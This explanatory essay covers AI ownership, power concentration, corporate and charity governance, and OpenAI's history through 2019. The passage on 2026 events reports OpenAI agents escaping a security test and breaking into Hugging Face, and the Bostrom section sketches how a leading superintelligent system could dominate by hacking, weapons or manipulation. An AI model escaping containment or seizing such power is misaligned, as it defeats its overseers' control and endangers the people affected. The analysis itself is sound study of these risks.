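# Private ownership of superintelligent AI, concentration of power, and nonprofit or public control

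## Owning, controlling and using an advanced AI system

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreement that one exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, mostly with private money. The worry about private ownership of such a system is that it could concentrate power, letting a few people decide matters for many others who cannot effectively refuse, remove or correct them. Proposed remedies include control by a charity, free publication of the technology, shared access, government projects and public shareholding. Each remedy changes a different part of what people loosely call ownership, so it helps to separate those parts first.

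### Profits, votes, command and access

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets through training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough compute (the chips and data centres that AI needs) can run the model. People use "ownership" to mean four different things: a claim on the profits from the model; a vote on who sits on the company's board of directors; day-to-day control, meaning the ability to copy the weights, retrain the model, change its instructions or switch it off; and permission to use the model, which a customer gains and can lose under a contract.

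Larch is an invented company whose founder holds 10% of the shares. Pension funds and other investors hold the rest, so if Larch pays its shareholders a billion dollars, she receives 100 million. But Larch's charter, its founding legal document, gives her class of shares 50.1% of the votes in any election of directors, so she alone picks the board. The board has hired someone else as chief executive to run the model, and a team of twenty engineers holds the passwords to the servers that store the weights. A hundred licensed customers, including hospitals, banks and a defence ministry, use the model over the internet, but they hold no shares and never see the weights.

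No single party has all the powers of an owner over Larch's model. The investors receive nine-tenths of the profits but cannot replace any of the directors. The founder can replace the whole board but has no authority to tell an engineer what to change. The engineers are able to copy the weights or secretly change how the model behaves, though they have no legal right to do either. The ministry may benefit from the model more than anyone else, but it would lose access if Larch ended its contract.

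An owner could realistically have 10% of the profits and 50.1% of the votes. Companies usually arrange this with "dual-class" stock, in which some shares carry extra votes. If a founder holds a fraction *e* of all shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else has one vote per share, her fraction of the votes is *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*). With ten votes a share, she reaches half the votes with one-eleventh of the equity, about 9.1%. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) examined the governance documents of American dual-class companies and found that over 80% let controllers reduce their stake below 10% of the equity without losing control. At Snap, the owner of Snapchat, the two founders could have kept control with only 1.4% of the equity each.

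Bebchuk and Kastiel object that nobody can vote such a controller out and that she bears little of the loss when she decides badly. At Larch, a pet project that destroys a billion dollars of value costs the founder $100 million, a loss she may be willing to accept. Even so, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* reports that the share of newly listing firms with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent wave concentrated in founder-led technology firms. It finds no evidence that chief executives of these firms stay in office longer, and it calls the research on how dual-class shares affect a company's value inconclusive. This dispute concerns investors' losses, which are a separate matter from what a founder with a locked majority might do to people outside the company.

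Even shareholders with a majority of the votes do not directly control a company's management. OpenAI and Anthropic have their legal home in Delaware, where the board manages the business unless the charter provides otherwise, and officers are chosen in the way the bylaws or the board prescribe (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*). *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a shareholder who was prevented by a voting agreement from electing a majority of the board. He wrote a new bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers directly, then used it on the chief executive. The court held that shareholders may not bypass the directors in this way unless the charter allows it. Shareholders normally remove a chief executive by electing a friendly board and having the board do it, which takes time, and the chief executive stays in command until then.

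### Companies, charities and the form in between

Shareholders in an ordinary company have both the profits and the votes. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove any director, with or without cause. But if the company elects its directors in staggered batches, shareholders normally need cause, and if the charter lets one class of shares elect its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. Directors may weigh the interests of employees or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A board that gave up a fortune purely for humanity's sake would therefore have a weak legal defense.

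A public benefit corporation loosens that last rule. It is still a for-profit company with shareholders, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Few people can enforce this requirement. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so the beneficiaries cannot sue. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, 2% would be worth about $17 billion; if the company were listed, $2 million in shares would be enough. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need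 not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no court there ruled on the duties of its directors until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, in which shareholders complained that a board committee had not properly tested the market before agreeing to a financing that would hand over control. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not simply get the best price for shareholders when they sell control, as ordinary directors must. It then applied the statute's safe harbour and dismissed the claims. The safe harbour protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve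 it. This gives strong protection to a board that puts the public first and, it seems, to one that favours its investors. A company can also give up its public benefit status, and Cooley notes that since 2020 it has no longer needed a supermajority of its shareholders to do so.

A charity may earn a profit, but it may not distribute that profit to the people who control it. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) attribute charities' lack of owners to this ban. A share is a claim on profits, usually with voting rights, so an organization that can't distribute profits has no shareholders. Typically the board chooses its own successors. Nobody can vote the directors out for misbehaving, and few people have much reason to sue them. Oversight falls to the state's attorney general, whose office, according to Hwang and Lund, generally lacks the resources and incentives to watch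 closely.

The attorney general's powers look formidable on paper. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* describes a charity's assets as irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes: directors who tire of the mission may dissolve the charity, but the assets must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar aims. A charity needs the attorney general's written consent before it converts into a for-profit company, and the office can ask a court to remove directors. It generally stays out of boardroom quarrels and contested elections, however, unless a complaint suggests a significant loss of charitable assets. (The guide also contains a trap for the reader. In California a "public benefit corporation" is a nonprofit, the commonest kind of charity, whereas in Delaware the same words mean a company with shareholders.)

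A nonprofit can also control a business. Eldar and Orberg define this as a structure in which a nonprofit owns a for-profit subsidiary and has decisive influence over it, typically through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint the board. Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex are examples. These firms have no shareholder guarding his own money, so on the usual theory they should be badly run. Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose people believe in can do much of what shareholders do, by giving managers a direction, motivating staff, and giving employees and customers a standard to hold the company to. They note that about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, and that the rate for nonprofit hospitals is 0.7 percentage points lower. This is decent evidence that firms without ordinary owners can last, but it doesn't show whether a board that picks its own successors would restrain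 itself or its managers if it controlled something as powerful as superintelligent AI.

### Power, and what would be new about superintelligence

Here, power means the ability to decide what happens to other people without needing their consent. Those who hold power are accountable when the people affected, or a body acting for them, can find out what was decided, demand reasons, and then reverse the decision or remove whoever made it. A shareholders' meeting provides accountability to shareholders, but not to Larch's customers or to someone whose hospital relies on Larch.

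*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) offers a workable test for when a company's position becomes dangerous in this sense. Marciniak says a firm exercises private governance when its contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate, such as what research the terms of service permit or whether an account stays open. The risk to people's rights is greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. Size alone does not count against a company on this test. Marciniak is concerned with European human rights law and today's market power, but a state agency that ran the only good model would meet the same four conditions just as easily.

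AI can give whoever controls it power mainly through wealth, political influence and force. If AI does work that people now get paid for, income moves from the workers to whoever has a claim on the system's profits. Marciniak also describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and their payments finance the next data centres. Money buys some political influence, and dependence brings more, because a government whose offices run on one company's model will hesitate to act against that company. AI can also provide force through cyberattacks, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Governments already have armies and police, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, stresses that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the AI companies themselves. A government with sole control of a superintelligence could use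 it to gain all three kinds of power.

Oil and railways also made a few owners rich and influential, but those owners still needed drillers, signalmen, and police to guard their property. Rulers have always depended on other people in the same way. A dictator cannot collect taxes or fire on a crowd alone. Clerks and soldiers have to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. Strikes, resignations, leaks and mutinies work because the powerful need that cooperation. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work could replace clerks, analysts and programmers, and with drones and robots it could replace some soldiers. Refusal would then do little to constrain the ruler. Research on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many willing people, starts from this observation.

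The argument relies on some assumptions. Chips, power stations and repairs depend on many people in several countries, and would continue to for some time after the first superintelligence. The argument also relies on the system doing what its holder wants.

### Today's developers

Only a few organisations, known as frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT-6 models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. China has its own developers, of which DeepSeek is probably the best known abroad. Chesterman observes that a small number of private companies now make many of the consequential decisions about frontier AI, such as what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

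These companies have quite different legal forms. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can remove them, though it holds only about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of its board, while special share classes affect the other votes. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary listed companies with dual-class stock.

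Two events in 2026 give an idea of what advanced AI systems can do. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, with claimed solutions to open problems, and warned that some of the results may contain errors. In July, according to a later report by OpenAI, hundreds of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither event demonstrates superintelligence, but the break-in shows that a company can have every legal right over a model and possess its weights, and still temporarily lose control of it.

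### Four questions for any arrangement

Whether a ministry or a company controls an AI system, forms of control differ in who decides what the system does, who can remove those people, who can use the system, and what happens under pressure.

Larch's board has formal authority, but the chief executive and twenty engineers make most decisions before the board hears of them. The founder can remove the directors, and through them the chief executive, but nobody can remove the founder. A hundred customers can use the model on Larch's terms. The engineers can use it too, perhaps with no limits and no record of their requests, and an outsider would have no way of knowing.

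Pressure is the hardest of the four to judge from documents, because a charter describes how a company is run in normal times. The company in the Delaware case of July 2026 had a public purpose and an independent committee of directors, but it also needed money. Two existing investors lent it money as debt that they could convert into shares, and conversion would raise their stake from roughly 25% to nearly 85%, as Simmerman and colleagues report. Larch could face the same pressure on a larger scale. Its next model may cost tens of billions of dollars, and investors who have so far accepted 49.9% of the votes may want more before they pay. A government might demand the weights, or the engineers might threaten to leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them. The founder's 50.1% is safe as long as Larch can do without what the investors, the government or the engineers could withhold.

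## Before 2019: fear of a single controller and the founding of OpenAI

Rivals, customers and governments usually limit what a company can do, however its owners have divided the votes. The first theorists of superintelligence worried about a project that had advanced so far that these limits no longer held. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton* (2006) called the result a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government, a dictator or a machine. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one would solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve.

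### How a small lead could become total

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how one AI project might get that far ahead. He treated the growth rate of a system's intelligence, *I*, as the skilled effort that goes into improving it (*O*, for optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (*R*, for recalcitrance). In symbols, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Once the system contributes more to its own improvement than they do, a point Bostrom called the crossover, *O* rises with *I*. If *O* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant, and *R* stays the same, then d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*R*)*I*, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals.

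Suppose two projects follow this curve and one is six months ahead. The leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower, where *L* is the lead and *T* the doubling time. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, and the follower can still compete. The factor rises to 64 if capability doubles every month, and to about 67 million if it doubles every week. The formula does not imply that the doubling time will be short. Recalcitrance might rise as the easy improvements run out, and growth would then slow however much effort went into improving the system.

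Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let one project achieve complete world domination. A superintelligent system might exploit such a lead by inventing weapons, breaking into computer networks or manipulating people. Whether the leading project gains this advantage depends largely on the length of the takeoff, his term for the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom judged that in technologies of this kind the nearest follower typically trails by a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days, the first project finishes before the second has begun, but if it lasts decades, several projects go through it together. Either outcome is possible if it lasts months or years.

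A project with such a lead might decline to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thought an AI would face fewer of the obstacles that restrain human leaders, such as disloyal subordinates, slow bureaucracies and doubt about whether the plan would work. He therefore proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle does not specify who decides what counts as a benefit, and OpenAI's founders later quarreled over who should decide.

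The economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, online, that a single AI project was unlikely to overtake the rest of the world. To do so, Hanson argued, the project would have to improve itself faster than everyone else combined was improving everything they used. He saw little precedent for that, because growth has come from many small innovations made in different places, and firms constantly buy and copy one another's. Hanson also doubted that intelligence was a single quantity that one discovery could multiply. He expected a capable AI to consist of many tools and a lot of knowledge, and he thought no one team would be best at producing all of it.

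Yudkowsky and Bostrom replied that Hanson's precedents all involve human organisations. Employees quit and take secrets with them, and large organisations slow down partly because their members want different things. A project whose researchers were copies of one AI could keep its discoveries secret and avoid much of that slowdown. This is a good reason to distrust history as a guide to such a project, though it doesn't show that recalcitrance would be low. Hanson's objection is strongest before the crossover, while progress still depends on people who publish, talk and change employers. With a monthly doubling, leaks that cut the leader's head start from six months to one would reduce its advantage from 64 times to 2.

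### DeepMind under Google

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people in most kinds of intellectual work. Until then, a single dominant AGI project had been a hypothetical scenario discussed in philosophy. The purchase gave the most ambitious AGI company to one of the world's richest corporations, which had more computers than any rival and whose two founders controlled the shareholder votes.

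DeepMind's founders had seen the problem themselves. Press reports at the time said that an ethics board was one of their conditions for selling to Google, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, later said that a ban on military use was another. But Google never published a list of the board's members. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the board had a veto, which systems it could inspect, or what would happen if Google ignored it.

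According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2021, the founders then spent years negotiating for something stronger, a legal structure like those that nonprofit groups use, arguing that a single corporation should not control such a powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. DeepMind had little to bargain with. In a January 2018 email, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put its 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million before the cost of compute, compared with roughly $20 billion of net income at Google's parent, Alphabet. The founders had sold their shares, and with them the legal power to change the company's form, so Google would have kept the company even if they had resigned.

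### A nonprofit to compete with Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the researchers would receive startup-like pay if the project worked.

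This email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with dozens of others, some from the court record and some that OpenAI published in its own defence. The two sides chose which emails to release and redacted parts of them. A reader also noticed that one sentence of an important 2017 email differs slightly between the court's copy and OpenAI's. Still, the founders wrote these messages years before anyone sued, so they are better evidence of motive than what either side has said since.

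Altman sent Musk a fuller plan in June 2015. The group would try to build a general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman thought a future in which such power was distributed looked the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where the right use was not obvious, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get equity in Y Combinator's startups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Whoever ran the team would probably not sit on the governing board. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

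The plan dealt carefully with the profit motive but barely addressed power. Nobody outside the group could have removed any of the five, and the people whose future they were deciding had no say in choosing them. By November the proposed board had changed to Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher they were recruiting from Google, and two outsiders whom the board would elect. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk was already questioning the nonprofit form and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

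OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns. In his draft of the announcement, Musk wrote that the aim was to spread AI as broadly as possible, as an extension of individual human wills, so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". He also told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Researchers like to publish, and OpenAI could not match the biggest salaries. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the entire team, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

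Musk had also insisted that OpenAI announce a $1 billion funding commitment so that it would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he had promised to cover whatever other donors did not. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's own later account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

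OpenAI's promise of openness was limited from early on. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and Musk forwarded the message to his partners. Sutskever accepted much of the argument. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. It would therefore make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should share the fruits of AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favored sharing everything in the short and perhaps the medium term because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

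The founders were partly open about this. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, who was running OpenAI day to day, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best for now but might not be later. He also explained the project's theory that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

### What openness would and would not do

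That theory was already contentious. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the fear of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values was justified, but that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open development should be. She cited a paper by Bostrom, already in circulation and published in a journal the following year, that remains the most careful early treatment of the question.

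In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. He thought this was good in the short run, because one person's use of software does not prevent another's, so free release spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. In the medium run, companies might invest less if they could not profit from exclusive discoveries, but they would still have other reasons to do research, including a head start over imitators and the ability to hire people who want a public reputation. He guessed that one developer choosing to be more open would speed up progress somewhat, but he could not say whether a rule forcing openness on everyone would speed it up or slow it down.

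Bostrom separated two long-run problems. The control problem is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people empowered by such a system to use it for the common good. Openness helps with part of the political problem, because one developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits when everybody has the same algorithms. But it can also make the control problem seriously worse.

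His main example is a developer that needs six more months to build and test safety controls after the rest of its system works. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can take that time and keep its lead. If shared code has reduced the gap to two months, a six-month delay would give the lead to another developer, which might skip the controls. A developer could also lose its lead if the controls made its system slower. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for them all to agree not to.

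Openness can also spread dangerous abilities. Bostrom imagined a world where it is cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism and prohibitively expensive to defend against it. If each holder of that technology has an independent 1% chance of releasing the organism, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five holders and about 63% with a hundred. Brockman's idea that many agents would restrain one another depends on defence keeping up with attack. Bostrom claimed only that nobody had grounds for confidence that it would do so for every technology a superintelligence might invent. He added that AI systems built from the same public code might all contain the same flaw, in which case having many of them would give little protection.

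Openness does not disperse power evenly. Once algorithms are freely available, developers differ mainly in their compute and data. If hardware is the bottleneck, influence goes to governments and companies that are already rich. But if hardware is plentiful and only one final insight is missing, open science lets a small team add that insight to everyone else's work and take the lead, which makes it more likely that a small group will seize control. Bostrom did not know whether hardware or insight would be the bottleneck.

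His verdict therefore varied with what a developer opens:

| What the developer opens | What it helps | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Cheap, wide use now; less chance that one developer monopolises the benefits | Closer races later; less room to pause; spread of dangerous abilities |
| Safety methods | Outside experts can find errors and rivals can adopt the methods | Little, unless they reveal much about the system itself |
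| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare and supervise | May intensify a race; shows a government when to take over a project |
| Goals, plans and governance | Trust between rivals, and less pressure to cut corners on safety | Little that Bostrom identified |

Bostrom considered the compromise that Sutskever had described privately, which was to start open and close when the critical time came. This might bring the early benefits of openness without the later race. But he pointed out that a policy a developer can reverse is not a credible commitment to share advanced AI, and such a commitment was one of the main reasons for wanting openness. If OpenAI might stop publishing just when its systems became powerful, the public would depend on whoever controlled OpenAI then.

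### The struggle for control in 2017

Control became an urgent issue because of the cost of compute. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a competitive cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times larger than before, because researchers had learned to run one big experiment across hundreds of chips. A month later he asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. He also wanted to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras, even though OpenAI had been created so that nobody would be too far ahead.

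Donations looked too small to fund OpenAI's work, and the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company. Brockman sketched a path from the nonprofit to a for-profit in 2018 and eventually to a government project, whose date he marked with two question marks. The founders could not agree on who would be in charge. Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk one non-negotiable demand through Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and the others. They wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI and that power over the company would be spread out after two or three years. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

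*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that Musk demanded a majority of the equity, initial control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI wrote this account as a defendant, but the account reproduces Musk's proposal of 13 September 2017. Under the proposal, investors in the first funding round, mostly Musk, would have the right to appoint four directors. Holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members and probably to 16. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the minimum he was comfortable with.

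The voting rule makes that "quickly" doubtful. Four of the seven seats would have been a majority, enough to choose a chief executive. Adding or removing a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, or six on a board of seven, so any two could block a newcomer. Once Musk had filled his four seats, the board could not have grown enough to end his majority without votes from his own appointees. He did not expect to fill those seats at once, and he wrote that if everyone else on the board opposed him, "we should probably lose". But his partners would have had no way to hold him to that.

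Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the proposed structure. On 20 September they admitted in an email to Musk that they had been careless about what control would mean if the company succeeded. They wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that although he said he did not want this, the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that he feared Hassabis might create one. Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter more than any individual in it. A founder's resignation would then no longer restrain whoever kept the company, as at DeepMind.

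In the same email, the two researchers wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment during the talks and did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They therefore had doubts about both of their partners, although OpenAI's retelling presents the dispute as one man's bid for power. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of their own equity keep them quiet.

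Musk answered within ten minutes that they could either leave or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Within days everyone had settled on the nonprofit. The founders had just agreed that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, but they fell back on it because they could not agree on who should have control.

In January 2018 Karpathy, by then at Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not raise money on Google's scale. He added that publishing its research might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more compute. This was Bostrom's hardware bottleneck. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using profits from self-driving cars to pay for AI research. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected, in the September email, to running a chip purchase through Tesla, which had a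 duty to maximize returns for its shareholders. According to OpenAI, the team did not want to work at Tesla.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the chance of OpenAI mattering beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI then raised far more money, so its later success does not disprove his prediction, but within four years it had released ChatGPT and Google was hurrying to respond. At least in this period, a leader's position was less secure than Musk or the theory of a runaway project suggested.

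### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter stating the principles it meant to follow. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI commits to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, is to humanity. Its position on openness follows Sutskever's 2016 email. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. Bostrom had already made much the same distinction between safety methods and other research.

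None of this gave humanity a way to enforce the duty. The Charter does not define "unduly" or name anyone to judge when OpenAI has broken its promise. The nonprofit's board, which chose its own members, would interpret the promise.

In its most unusual promise, the Charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on each case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Brockman had expressed the attitude behind this promise in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies. In Bostrom's example, a developer with a two-month lead cannot spend six months on safety work without being overtaken. Such a promise from its rival would let the developer take the six months.

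The promise depended on OpenAI's own judgment of whether the other project shared its values, took safety seriously enough and had a better-than-even chance of success. Most companies think they are more careful than their rivals, so they would rarely find one that qualified. If two close competitors each believed they were ahead, neither would step aside. The leading project would also have to accept OpenAI's help.

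The Charter's clause on races also conflicts with its clause on power. If the second-placed project gives its staff and computers to the first, the first gets further ahead of everyone else, and Bostrom thought a long lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. The Charter accepts a more dominant project in exchange for a less hurried one. That may be sensible if an unsafe system is the greater danger, but it makes the governance of the winning project crucial, and the Charter's only condition on governance is that the project be "value-aligned".

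In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer contain the promise. That month, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one would have the ring.

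## 2019 to 2022: outside capital, withheld models and promises to share profits

When OpenAI published its Charter, it still relied on donations. Donors gave the nonprofit $137 million in cash, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). Amazon added $1.8 million in cloud credits and discounts, and Google and Microsoft Azure added at least $50 million each, bringing the total to about $240 million. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise around $10 billion to build AGI, roughly forty times as much.

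OpenAI published these figures when it wanted to change its structure again, so it had a reason to stress how far donations had fallen short. But older evidence supports the same conclusion. In December 2018, Musk told his former partners that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI (2024) released that email after he sued.

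Donations were a poor way to fund compute because OpenAI's costs kept growing and its rivals did not pay the same prices. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI ... Got Into Bed With Microsoft*, pointed out that many corporate labs belonged to large cloud companies and did not have to pay market rates for server time. OpenAI had to buy from such companies or ask them for favours. In 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the newest chips so that OpenAI could train a system to play the video game Dota 2. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reports that a Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter". Although OpenAI's founders had set out to counter Google, OpenAI took the project there.

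### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of its staff. It was a limited partnership in which the nonprofit, as general partner, ran the business, and investors and employees, as limited partners, shared in the profits. Every limited partner signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result.

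The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including payouts. Three of the eight directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. Reid Hoffman, one of the five outside directors, had invested through his charitable foundation. OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

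Investors could earn a profit only up to a limit that OpenAI negotiated with each of them in advance. For the first round the limit was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits later. Any profit above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could collect up to $1 billion. The round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors together could collect up to a little over $10 billion. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whom it would pay first. The table assumes that the round raised exactly $100 million and that its investors receive all payouts, in proportion to their stakes, until they reach their caps.

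| Total profits paid out | The $10 million investor | Other first-round investors | The nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | Nothing |
| $11 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $90 billion |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could pay out $10 billion without any of it reaching the nonprofit. Employees and later investors also had claims, which would raise the amount OpenAI had to pay out before the nonprofit received anything. For the public to benefit, the company would also have to pay out its profits rather than spend them on more computers, and the nonprofit would have to spend its share well.

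OpenAI answered that AGI would be worth many times the caps, so most of the value would still go to humanity. The last row shows how that could happen. But in July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly by selling cloud computing to OpenAI, which the cap did not limit.

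It was also unclear who would hold OpenAI to its cap on investors' returns. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop the cap from rising from 100 times their investment to 1,000, given that OpenAI had already gone from nonprofit to capped profit. Investors had the clearest financial interest in the cap, and they wanted it higher. The public could enforce neither the cap nor the Charter. Irpan's suspicion was sound, since OpenAI later removed the caps on Microsoft's returns altogether.

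### What Microsoft got for a billion dollars

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. Some of the cash would therefore return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and had not used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns.

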